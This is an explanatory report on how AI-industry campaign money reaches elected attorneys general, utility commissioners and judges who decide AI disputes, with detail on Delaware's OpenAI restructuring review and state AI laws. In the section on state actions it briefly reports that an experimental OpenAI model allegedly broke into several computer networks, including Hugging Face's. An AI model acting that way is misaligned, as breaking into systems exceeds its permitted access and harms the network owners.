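# Campaign money and the impartiality of elected officials who decide AI disputes

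## Elected officials, campaign money and the meaning of capture

After a review of more than a year, Kathy Jennings, the elected attorney general of Delaware, decided in October 2025 not to object to the restructuring of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In August 2026, while Jennings was running for a third term, an outside group called the Statehouse Fund launched a $500,000 campaign to support her after receiving $525,000 from Public First Action, a nonprofit to which the AI company Anthropic has given $40 million (Baker, 2026, *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*). Jennings won the Democratic primary in September, and Democrats kept every statewide office in November, including hers (Byrne, 2026, *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races*).

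In the United States, elected officials decide many disputes about AI, such as whether a chatbot company broke a consumer law or whether households should help pay for the power line to a data centre. Companies with a stake in these disputes have begun to supply some of the money for election campaigns. Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, put the AI money in state-level races at more than $20 million by August 2026, mostly from Meta and Google. That count comes from the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the large technology companies.

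The donors want different things. Leading the Future, a $140 million network of political committees backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, mostly supports candidates friendly to the industry. Public First Action, which had raised $80 million by June 2026, supports candidates who favour regulation. Most of the state races that Jenkins describes are for governor or the legislature, offices whose holders write or sign rules. Donations are more worrying when they go to officials who apply the rules to a particular company or project, because those officials owe the parties before them a fair hearing.

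### Three kinds of official who adjudicate

To adjudicate, in the strict sense, is to hear a dispute and rule on it, as a judge does. Attorneys general and utility commissioners also decide how the law applies to a particular party, often without a judge's involvement, so a broader sense of the word that covers all three is useful.

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the office's common functions include controlling the state's litigation and conducting investigations, and its main fields include antitrust, charities and consumer protection. The office decides whether to sue a company, on what terms to settle, and sometimes whether to oppose a transaction.

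The OpenAI review was a decision of the last kind. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and OpenAI's stated beneficiary is all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings made her consent conditional on commitments from the company, including that the nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the directors of the new for-profit company and that a safety committee can halt the release of a model. An elected official and her staff negotiated these terms, which a court might otherwise have put into an order.

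Utility commissioners regulate electricity companies. They rule on rate rises and the construction of power plants, so they decide much of what a data centre pays for its power and what its neighbours pay because of it. Some states call the commission a public utility commission and others call it a public service commission.

Federal judges fall outside the question because the president appoints them for life and they never need donors for another campaign. Their courts hear some AI disputes, but *Free to Judge* (Shepherd and Kang, 2023) counts seventeen state judges for every federal one.

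### How many of them face voters

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the governor appoints the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses by secret ballot in Maine, and the state Supreme Court chooses in Tennessee. New Hampshire's governor needs the approval of a separate body, the Executive Council, says MultiState, a firm that follows state politics for its clients. Elected attorneys general serve four-year terms everywhere except Vermont, where the term is two years.

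An elected attorney general may also be considering a run for higher office. The law review article *Does Method Matter?* (2025) finds that elected attorneys general are more likely than appointed ones to seek higher office afterwards. At least six sitting attorneys general were running for governor in 2026, and ten sitting governors had been attorneys general, according to the Associated Press' *Big money flows into state attorney general races*. An attorney general's next election may therefore be for a different office, and a donor who matters in one race may matter more in the other.

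The usual figure, from Shepherd's *Money, Politics, and Impartial Justice* (2009), is that about nine in ten state judges face voters in some type of election. Shepherd adds that state courts handle more than 90 percent of the country's judicial business. If we multiply the nine-in-ten figure by Shepherd and Kang's figure for the share of American judges who are state judges, roughly 85 percent of all American judges, including federal judges, answer to voters at some point. This estimate is rough because the two figures are fourteen years apart, but no plausible correction would make elected judges a minority.

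Judicial elections can be partisan, nonpartisan or retention elections. In a partisan election, the ballot shows each candidate's party. In a nonpartisan election it does not, though parties and interest groups can still spend on the race. In a retention election, the sitting judge has no opponent, and voters decide whether to give the judge another term. Pennsylvania's judges win their seats in partisan elections and keep them through retention votes. In some other states, the governor appoints judges and voters later decide whether to keep them. A donor can threaten to fund a rival in a contested race, but in a retention election can only threaten to fund a campaign for a "no" vote.

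Utility commissions are unusual because most states do not elect them. Voters choose commissioners in ten states: Alabama, Arizona, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, North Dakota, Oklahoma and South Dakota (MultiState, 2025). All ten hold partisan elections, according to Ballotpedia's *Nebraska Public Service Commission election, 2026*. MultiState counted nine states with seats up in 2026, for a total of 14 seats. Canary Media's *Voters in 9 states will pick the people overseeing their power bills* also counted nine states, but Ballotpedia counted seven.

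South Carolina's General Assembly elects the state's utility commissioners, and the public has no vote. The state is easy to misclassify because its consumer office announced in SC Utility Consumer's *2026 Elections at the PSC* (2026) that four commissioners had won election in March.

The utility commission races in these ten states used to attract little attention, but in 2026 they drew millions of dollars in outside spending, Krugman (2026) reported in *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions*. Consumer and environmental groups also took more interest in them, so not all of that money should be assumed to come from industry.

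### The routes money takes

The simplest way to give a candidate money is to contribute directly to their campaign. State law usually limits these contributions. Delaware caps them at $600 or $1,200, depending on the office, and sets higher limits for gifts to political action committees ($5,000) and parties ($20,000). These figures come from the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings defeats Koch billionaire-backed effort to upend Delaware's election transparency laws* (2026), a press release that is strongly partisan in tone. The department was defending the state's rules in court.

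Under the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling, the law cannot cap independent spending, in which an outside group buys advertisements for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. The group is often a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend without limit as long as it stays independent. The Statehouse Fund's $500,000 for Jennings was more than four hundred times the largest gift one donor could have made to her campaign.

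The Democratic and Republican attorneys general associations, DAGA and RAGA, each raise money nationally, including from companies, and work to elect their party's candidates for attorney general. The Associated Press reported that the Republican organisations for these races took in a record $29 million in 2025, and that their Democratic counterparts took in $28 million, about twice their usual total at that stage. Donors to attorney general contests included technology companies, tobacco companies and law firms, all of which the winners could later investigate. When a company gives to an association that then chooses which races to support, the company's tie to any one attorney general is loose and hard for outsiders to see.

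The fourth route is through nonprofits that need not name their donors. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a tax category for advocacy groups that may engage in some politics. Delaware requires outside groups to identify anyone who gives more than $100 towards their election spending, and a federal appeals court turned away a challenge to that rule on 31 August 2026, Delaware News reported. But if the donor is a nonprofit, the public filing names the nonprofit rather than its donors. The public knows about Anthropic's $40 million because Anthropic reported it. The company says the money "can not be used to influence the election of any candidate", but outsiders can't check that from a filing that lists only Public First Action.

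Judicial races have the same problem on a larger scale. Shepherd and Kang write that 82 percent of interest-group spending in them falls under disclosure rules too weak to reveal the individual source. Any total for AI money in judges' races should therefore count as a minimum.

### Capture, selection and bias

Capture occurs when a decision-maker's rulings or enforcement choices shift in an interest's favour because of what that interest gives or may withhold. An official who would have decided the same way without the money has not been captured, however large the contribution.

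In a hypothetical case, a data-centre developer asks a state commission to spread the cost of a new power line over all customers, and households object. Ruth Alder, one of the commissioners, votes for the developer, which had given $2 million to a group that supported her at the last election.

Perhaps Alder has argued for fifteen years that large customers lower everybody's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid, and the developer backed her because it had looked up her old votes. This is the selection effect, in which donors back candidates who already agree with them. Money and decisions then line up although the money changes no one's mind, and this is not a form of capture. Or perhaps Alder privately thinks the developer should pay for its own line, but she faces the voters again in eighteen months and expects the next $2 million to go to her opponent if she says so. This is the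 biasing effect, a form of capture in which officials decide differently than they otherwise would in order to keep donors for the next election.

A donation and a favorable vote look the same whether the money biased the official or went to someone who already agreed with the donor, which is called selection. Observing more cases does not by itself separate the two. Suppose commissioners with developers among their donors side with developers in 70 percent of disputes, and other commissioners do so in 50 percent of similar disputes. Suppose also that the first group would have sided with developers 64 percent of the time if none of its members ever had to run again. Then 6 of the 20 percentage points between the groups are bias, and the remaining 14 are mostly selection. Nobody observes the 64 percent directly, so researchers have to estimate it from situations in which officials no longer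 face another election. The studies that attempt this for judges are the best evidence on the subject.

Campaign money can do harm by affecting who wins office, even if it changes no official's mind. If the $2 million put Alder in office ahead of a candidate who would have voted the other way, the developer got a ruling it would not otherwise have had. A reasonable reply is that voters heard both candidates and chose one, and that backing people you agree with is a normal part of democracy. This reply is stronger for an attorney general, who openly campaigns on what to enforce, than for a judge, who is supposed to come to each case without a policy agenda.

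In Delaware, Jennings's campaign manager said the Statehouse Fund probably supported her for her "public stance on needing guardrails around AI". That is a claim of selection, meaning that the donor backed a candidate who already agreed with it. Her primary opponent, Dwayne Bensing, said she was "cozying up" to companies she should be regulating, which comes close to a charge of capture. The spending is consistent with both accounts. The donor's support for regulation does not settle the question either, because an attorney general who sued an AI company to please a donor who wanted strict rules would be as captured as one who dropped a suit to please the company.

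The distinction matters most when a state chooses a remedy. A single term with no re-election would free the second Alder, who is afraid of losing her donor, but would not change how the first one rules. A state that mistakes selection for bias may therefore abolish re-election and find that the rulings hardly change. Shepherd and Kang favour a single term for judges because they conclude that the pressure comes much more from the next campaign than from gratitude for the last one. Recusal, in which an official steps aside from a case because of a conflict of interest, would take either Alder off the power-line dispute, but it helps only if the same donor did not also back her replacement. Public financing would reduce a candidate's dependence on donors, though it cannot stop an outside group from spending. Appointment ends the campaign but gives the choice to a governor, who also has donors.

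Anyone weighing a particular dispute does best to start with the official who will decide it, since a gift to an attorney general matters little if the case is before a federal judge. The next step is to trace the money back through whichever of the four routes it took. Only then is it worth using the research on donors and decisions to estimate roughly how much the money could influence this decision. That research is much stronger for judges than for attorneys general or commissioners. The estimate bears on whether the official should step aside from the case, and on whether the state should change how it pays for campaigns or fills the office.

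## Finding which elected official decides an AI or computing dispute

The official who decides a dispute is the one whose choice nobody else can easily undo. News coverage often focuses on someone else, such as the governor who signed the law or an attorney general who is only one of the parties. Asking six questions in order usually identifies the right person.

1. What rule is the dispute about? An AI statute, a consumer law, a charity's legal duties, an electricity rate and a zoning map all lead to different officials.
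2. Who may enforce the rule? Most statutes say so in a section headed "enforcement", "violations" or "penalties".
3. May private people sue? Lawyers call this a private right of action. Where it exists, an official's refusal to act does not end the matter.
4. Who hears the case? It may be a judge, a commission, a city council or nobody.
5. How did that person get the job, and what must he or she do to keep it? The answer can differ between two courts in the same state.
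6. Who can overturn the decision, and how willing are they to do it?

The fifth question also applies to anyone named in answer to the sixth, because the judges who review a decision may face voters even if the person who made it does not.

| Dispute | Who decides first | How that official gets the job | Can private people start a case? | Who can overturn the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a state AI law in California, New York, Texas or Colorado | Attorney general | Election | Not under these laws | Almost nobody if the attorney general declines to sue; state judges if the case goes ahead |
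| Harm from a chatbot, under general consumer law | A state trial judge, once someone sues | Varies by state | Often | State appeal courts |
| Restructuring of a nonprofit AI company | Attorney general | Election in Delaware and California | Rarely | Almost nobody if the attorney general consents |
| Electricity rates and contracts for data centres | Utility commission | Election in ten states, appointment in most others | Customers can often take part | State appeal courts |
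| Permission to build a data centre | City council or county board | Election | Neighbours can often appeal | State trial court, sometimes a referendum |
| Whether a state AI law is constitutional | Federal judge, if the challenger sues there | Presidential appointment for life | Yes, if the law affects them | Federal appeal courts |

### The enforcement clauses of four state AI laws

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation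 and allows only the attorney general to sue for it. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to the penalty, so the investigation and publicity will probably hurt a company more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on similar companies from 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) allows the attorney general to sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act gives private people no right to sue.

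New York has a second, smaller enforcer. The act gives oversight to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). Large developers must file a disclosure statement with that office before they operate a frontier model in the state, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026). After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

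Texas regulates how AI is used more than how large the model is. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, bans systems built with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Residents can complain through the attorney general's website, and the attorney general may then demand information from the company. The attorney general cannot sue a company that, within 60 days of receiving a notice of violation, fixes the problem and files a written statement with evidence. Otherwise, penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it does not. A state licensing agency can add its own sanctions, but only after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended them.

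Colorado's legislature replaced its 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, before it took effect. From 30 June 2026, that act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), was approved on 14 May and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, home purchases, loans, insurance and health care. Companies must tell people that they use such a system, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, and let people correct wrong data. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

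The January date may have little effect at first. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued in April to block the 2024 act, and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to suspend enforcement while the case is pending. LawFuel reports that the suspension also covers the new act and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days to make that request once the state finishes writing its rules. Weiser's office took comments on draft rules until 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Weiser has served Colorado's limit of two consecutive terms, so someone else will handle enforcement. Tracing campaign money in Colorado therefore means looking at the 2026 race for the office as well as at Weiser's own donors.

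### Why a single enforcer has so much discretion

There are good reasons to let only the attorney general enforce a new law. Companies get one reading of the rules instead of many private suits testing every clause, and voters can remove an attorney general who does the job badly. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that people whose rights a company violates cannot hold it to account in court.

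The objection is strongest when the attorney general does nothing. Suppose a large developer in California discovers a critical safety incident and reports it after 40 days instead of 15. The report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 exempts the report from the state's public records law. If the attorney general reviews the file and decides not to sue, there is no court order to appeal, and nobody else can claim the penalty. From 2027 the emergency office will publish an annual summary of incidents, but it must anonymise and combine them, so outsiders might never learn that there was a case to bring.

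An attorney general who does sue has to persuade a judge, and the company can appeal. Undue favour is therefore harder to detect when the donor wants leniency than when the donor wants strict enforcement. But the threat of a suit can push a company into a settlement that no judge examines closely, which narrows the difference.

The absence of a lawsuit is weak evidence of capture by itself. The facts may not support a case, or the company may have fixed the problem within the 60 days it is allowed. The office may also lack staff. Colorado's legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the new act in its first budget year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. The act gives outsiders some help by requiring the attorney general to report each year, from January 2028, how many enforcement actions the office brought and how many companies got time to fix a violation.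 That requirement expires at the start of 2030, after two reports.

Older laws also leave room for private suits. Colorado's act preserves existing rights under discrimination, consumer protection and product liability law. SB 53 lets employees who work on safety incidents ask a state court for protection against retaliation, although they cannot sue for the underlying breach. In November 2026 a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A dispute that seems impossible to bring under an AI statute may still be brought under another law, before a different official.

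### The review of OpenAI's restructuring

The most consequential decision that state attorneys general have made about an AI company fell under charity law, not an AI statute. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represented its beneficiaries. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI therefore needed both officials to accept its plans to restructure.

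Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. That plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After Jennings and Bonta pressed the company, it proposed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control and put the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Jennings's office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to study the deal. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the office wanted safety to come before profit and the nonprofit to keep control, get fair financial treatment and have fair access to the technology.

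Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" on 28 October 2025. Besides the nonprofit's power to appoint directors and the safety committee's power to halt a release, she obtained these commitments:

- On safety and security questions, the new company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee stays with the nonprofit, and can demand precautions even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow a release.
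- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, but may observe all the company's board meetings.
- The nonprofit can use the company's research, models and staff to advance its mission.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
- The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

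Bonta approved the plan in the same month, also after asking for changes. Moore (2026) reported for the newsroom Sludge, in *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*, that former employees and legal experts had signed an open letter against the move away from nonprofit status. Steven Adler, who once led safety work at OpenAI, said after the agreement that the safety committee needed more independence. The commitments give this criticism some support, because only two of the nonprofit's directors have to stay off the company's board, so the nonprofit's board can consist mostly of people it is supposed to supervise.

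The critics had little chance to challenge the decision in court. If Jennings had objected, OpenAI could have taken the dispute to Delaware's Court of Chancery, whose judges the governor appoints. Because she consented, there was no judgment to appeal, and members of the public usually lack the personal legal stake a court requires to hear a challenge. Nothing here suggests that Jennings decided wrongly, but her decision was effectively final in Delaware, so the money around her next election is worth examining.

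### State actions against AI companies

Attorneys general have used tools against AI companies that vary widely in force, and letters are among the weakest. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about chatbots' conversations with children. The National Association of Attorneys General noted that the letter proposed no specific enforcement. A second letter in December demanded stronger safeguards.

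Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI after one of its experimental models allegedly broke into several computer networks in July 2026, including the AI company Hugging Face's. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show that they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Voters elect the attorney general in all of these states except Alaska.

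A subpoena, unlike a letter, legally requires an answer. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, led a group of states that subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 about its advertising and its treatment of minors, Moore reported. Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

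Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the chatbot company Character.AI in January 2026 over harms to children. In June, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company concealed safety risks, especially to young people. Moore describes the Kentucky case as the first state suit against an AI chatbot company and the Florida case as the first civil suit by a state against OpenAI. Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. According to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. Several of the companies under scrutiny give money to the attorneys general associations.

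A state suing under its own law normally files in its own trial courts. Companies often move cases to federal court by arguing that the two sides are citizens of different states, but a state is not legally a citizen of any state, so this argument usually fails against an attorney general. A company can still try to move the case by showing that it depends on federal law.

The judges in these courts also face voters:

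- Florida and California elect trial judges in nonpartisan elections, though governors fill many seats that fall vacant mid-term. Governors appoint the appeal judges, who then face retention votes.
- Kentucky elects both trial and appeal judges in nonpartisan elections.
- New York elects the justices of its main trial court in partisan elections for 14-year terms. The governor appoints the judges of the highest court.
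- Texas elects nearly all its judges in partisan elections.
- Colorado's governor appoints judges from a commission's list, and they then face retention votes.

An elected attorney general can bring a suit over a chatbot in Kentucky, and elected trial and appeal judges can decide it. An attorney general often has some choice of which county to file in, so the trial judge is not known until the state files.

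### Disputes over power and land for data centres

A utility commission can rule on a data centre's electricity in several kinds of case. In a rate case, the commission decides how much a utility may collect and how to divide the bill among households, shops and large users. It may also create a separate rate for very large customers, approve a special contract between the utility and one data centre, or license a new power plant or line.

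Attorneys general often appear in these cases as parties, usually on the side of households. Moore counted at least six states that had recently challenged utility rate increases, and described three disputes that end up before quite different people:

- In Arizona, Kris Mayes, an elected attorney general who was seeking another term, tried to block rate rises before an elected commission. Appeals over rates go to the state Court of Appeals, whose judges the governor appoints and voters can remove.
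- In North Carolina, Attorney General Jeff Jackson asked an appointed commission to set separate rates for large users such as data centres. Appeals in general rate cases go straight to the state Supreme Court, whose justices win their seats in partisan elections.
- In Michigan, Attorney General Dana Nessel asked an appointed commission to reconsider its approval of power for a campus planned by Oracle and OpenAI. Appeals go to judges who win nonpartisan elections.

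Campaign money could matter in North Carolina as well as in Arizona, because a donor could give to the North Carolina justices who hear appeals from the commission. Someone who checked only the commission would miss this. The justices have less influence than the commission, though, because courts usually defer to a commission on technical questions and correct it mainly for legal errors or a lack of evidence.

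Nebraska elects its utility commissioners, but they do not set electricity rates. Public bodies supply the state's power and set their own prices, and voters elect the boards of its large power districts. City-owned utilities and cooperatives elsewhere often work similarly. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints, oversees wholesale power prices and interstate transmission, so some costs are outside state officials' control.

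Local governments decide land use in most places. If a site's zoning doesn't allow a data centre, the developer asks the city council or county board to rezone it. Courts in most states treat this vote as lawmaking and overturn it only if it was arbitrary or broke a required procedure. If the zoning already allows data centres under certain conditions, a board decides whether the project meets them, and courts usually examine more closely whether the evidence supports the decision. Opponents challenge either decision first in a state trial court, and in some states they can also force a referendum on a rezoning.

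State officials can also take the decision away from local boards. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year halt to construction of data centres that use more than 50 megawatts, while the state writes new rules. The order makes a donation to a town board member matter much less for projects of that size.

### Federal limits on state officials

A company that objects to a state AI law can ask a federal judge to block it. In December 2025 xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over AB 2013, a state law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. The company argued that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the suit continued, Moore reported. The court had not yet made a final decision on whether the law is constitutional.

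xAI's Colorado suit, filed on 9 April 2026, went differently. It made six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, including that the 2024 act violated free speech and equal protection. On 24 April the federal government moved to join the company's side, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the act denied equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups.

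Cole reported in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that Weiser agreed to the suspension of enforcement that same afternoon. The court approved the suspension but did not order it over his objection. Even in a federal case, an elected attorney general keeps a good deal of power by deciding how hard to defend the law and whether to make a deal. Campaign money may therefore influence the state's defense, even though federal judges are insulated from it.

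The Colorado intervention was part of a wider policy. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, a December 2025 executive order set up a process for discouraging and challenging state AI laws and created a task force to litigate against them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override one.

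Congress has considered several ways to override, or preempt, state laws. A House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties had already urged Congress to reject a ban on state AI laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. They argued that states can respond faster to new risks, but they were also defending their own powers.

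SB 53 already gives way to conflicting federal law, and it lets California's emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. How much power attorneys general would lose under a federal statute depends on its exceptions. If Congress displaced only laws written specifically for AI, they would lose the power to seek penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act but keep the consumer and charity powers that Uthmeier and Jennings used. A broader statute could also end some of those cases, and would move the decision from elected state officials to federal officials and judges, most of whom are not elected.

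## Tracing AI industry money to the official

Once it is clear which official will decide a dispute, the next step is to find out who funded that official's campaign. Tracing the money back from the official works better than starting from a company, because a large AI company's money may reach hundreds of candidates, most of whom will never rule on anything that affects the company.

### Where to look

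Four sets of records cover most of the money:

- The state's elections or ethics agency publishes filings from candidates' campaigns and from outside groups that spend on state races. These usually list each donor's name, the date and the amount.
- DAGA and RAGA file with the Internal Revenue Service, because both are 527 organisations, a tax category for political groups. Their Form 8872 lists everyone who gave at least $200 in a year and what the group spent.
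- Super PACs that spend on races for Congress file with the Federal Election Commission. Those filings help with state races too, because the same networks often work at both levels.
- Some companies announce or publish their political gifts. No federal law makes them list everything they give.

Money from the associations is the easiest to misread. Between January 2025 and July 2026, Brenna Bird, Iowa's Republican attorney general, raised $6.9 million for re-election. Little Village, an Iowa magazine, found that the RAGA Action Fund had given $5 million of it, or 73 percent. Iowa lets super PACs give directly to candidates for state office, though federal law forbids such contributions in races for Congress.

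Bird clearly depended on RAGA, but the filings do not show that she depended on any company that gives to it. The associations report who gave and which candidates they helped, but they do not match donors to candidates, as the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, pointed out about the 2018 races. They also run several funds. Judging by its name, the DAGA Individual Fund, a super PAC that gave to Bird's opponent, may hold only individuals' gifts. The Center for Political Accountability's *Courting Risk* (2024) goes about as far as the records allow. It lists companies' gifts to the two associations since the 2014 elections alongside state and federal records of how the associations spent their money. That method can show only that a company helped fund an association that spent heavily in Iowa.

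### The Delaware trail, step by step

The money is easier to trace in Delaware, where it leads to Kathy Jennings, an official who has already decided a major AI case, the restructuring of OpenAI. According to the state's campaign finance records, the Statehouse Fund received $525,000 from Public First Action and then launched its campaign of about $500,000 for Jennings in August 2026. The fund describes its purpose as promoting AI regulation.

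The next step back is Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, so public filings don't show where the money came from before that. Its 2026 tax return will report its political spending but may not be public until November 2027.

Tracing the money beyond this point depends on what donors choose to reveal. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to the group. On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and said that neither gift may be used to influence federal, state or local elections, a limit the February announcement did not mention.

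Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's July gift brought the total to at least $100 million, so the company had supplied at most about 40 percent. If we spread every donor's money evenly over everything the group paid for, no more than $210,000 of the Statehouse Fund's $525,000 came from Anthropic. If the restriction works as the company describes, none of the fund's money did.

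Even if the restriction is real, Anthropic's money may have indirectly increased Public First Action's election spending. The group had at least $60 million from other donors, more than a hundred times what it gave the Statehouse Fund, so it did not need Anthropic's money for that contribution. But if Anthropic pays for the group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Outsiders cannot see the accounts that would show whether this happened.

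Baker reported that Dwayne Bensing, who ran against Jennings in the Democratic primary, asked why Anthropic had not given to a 501(c)(3), a charity barred from taking part in election campaigns, if it only wanted to educate the public. The question is fair, but it has an innocent answer. Charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying, and Anthropic wanted to support policy work as well as education.

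Carter Gramiak, Jennings's campaign manager, dismissed Bensing's charge that Jennings was "cozying up" to AI companies as "cornball rhetoric" and called the Statehouse Fund "a pro-regulation group". When asked for details, Gramiak pointed to the OpenAI restructuring and credited Jennings with its safety commitments. Bensing replied that the new structure gives the public less protection than the old nonprofit did.

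Jennings consented to the restructuring on 28 October 2025, and Public First Action's founders did not announce the group until November, so its money could only affect her later decisions. She still oversees OpenAI's commitments, and Anthropic is one of OpenAI's main competitors. A donor that favours strict rules for the whole industry could therefore also gain if Jennings were strict with OpenAI. Baker's report contains no sign that Anthropic or the fund asked her for anything.

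The Statehouse Fund spent slightly more than Jennings's own campaign had to work with. Counting what each campaign had spent since January and what it still had in the bank in August:

| Source | Amount | Candidate it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Statehouse Fund | about $500,000 | Jennings |
| Jennings's campaign | about $475,000 | Jennings |
| Justice for All PAC | about $150,000 | Jennings |
| Bensing's campaign | about $125,000 | Bensing |
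| Patty Rickman's campaign | about $10,600 | Rickman |

Spending on Jennings's side was nine times Bensing's, and would have been about five times Bensing's without the Statehouse Fund. The Justice for All PAC got $246,000 from Mike Houghton, a Wilmington lawyer and longtime friend of Jennings who has done legal work for OpenAI. Houghton said that this work was limited, that he took no part in the restructuring talks, and that neither OpenAI nor any related entity had given to the PAC.

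Bouthier (2026) reported in *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General* that Jennings took 71.2 percent of the September vote, Bensing 23.7 percent and Rickman 5.1 percent. In November Jennings won a third term with 63.6 percent against the Republican, Dave Graham. The Statehouse Fund could have decided the primary only by moving about 20,000 of the 86,000 voters from Bensing to Jennings. Half a million dollars of advertising almost certainly did not move that many toward an incumbent who also had the governor's support. The money probably did not change who holds the office, so any effect on decisions would have to come through Jennings's gratitude or hopes for a later race.

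Outside spending in Delaware's lower-profile races tripled from the last midterms to more than $3 million (Carlin, 2026, *Delaware faces a future of outsized campaign spending*), and it may grow further.

### AI companies' gifts to DAGA and RAGA

In July 2026 Moore reviewed the associations' tax filings for January 2025 to June 2026. The table combines figures from that review with the main actions attorneys general took involving each donor, before or after the gifts. "Chatbot letter" means the August 2025 letter from 44 attorneys general about children's safety.

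| Company | To DAGA | To RAGA | Earlier giving | Attorneys general's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $50,000 (Nov 2025), $250,000 (June 2026) | $250,000 (spring 2026), plus gifts in 2025 | Smaller gifts to both | $1.375 billion Texas settlement (May 2025), chatbot letter |
| Meta | $5,000 (Nov 2025), $200,000 (April 2026) | $200,000 (spring 2026) | Similar sums to DAGA | Texas investigation of its AI chatbots (2025), chatbot letter |
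| Amazon | $125,000 (June 2025), $30,000 (Oct 2025), $125,000 (June 2026) | $125,000 (spring 2026), plus gifts in 2025 | Similar sums to DAGA | Moore lists none |
| OpenAI | $75,000 (April 2025), $125,000 (March 2026) | $75,000 (May 2025) | None to DAGA | Restructuring review (2024–25), multistate subpoena and Florida suit (June 2026), California suit (Nov 2026) |
| xAI | $25,000 (4 May 2026) | None | None | California investigation of sexual deepfakes (Jan 2026), chatbot letter |
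| Anthropic | None | $250,000 (6 May 2026) | None | Chatbot letter |
| Microsoft | $52,500 in two gifts | Moore lists none | Similar sums to DAGA | Moore lists none |

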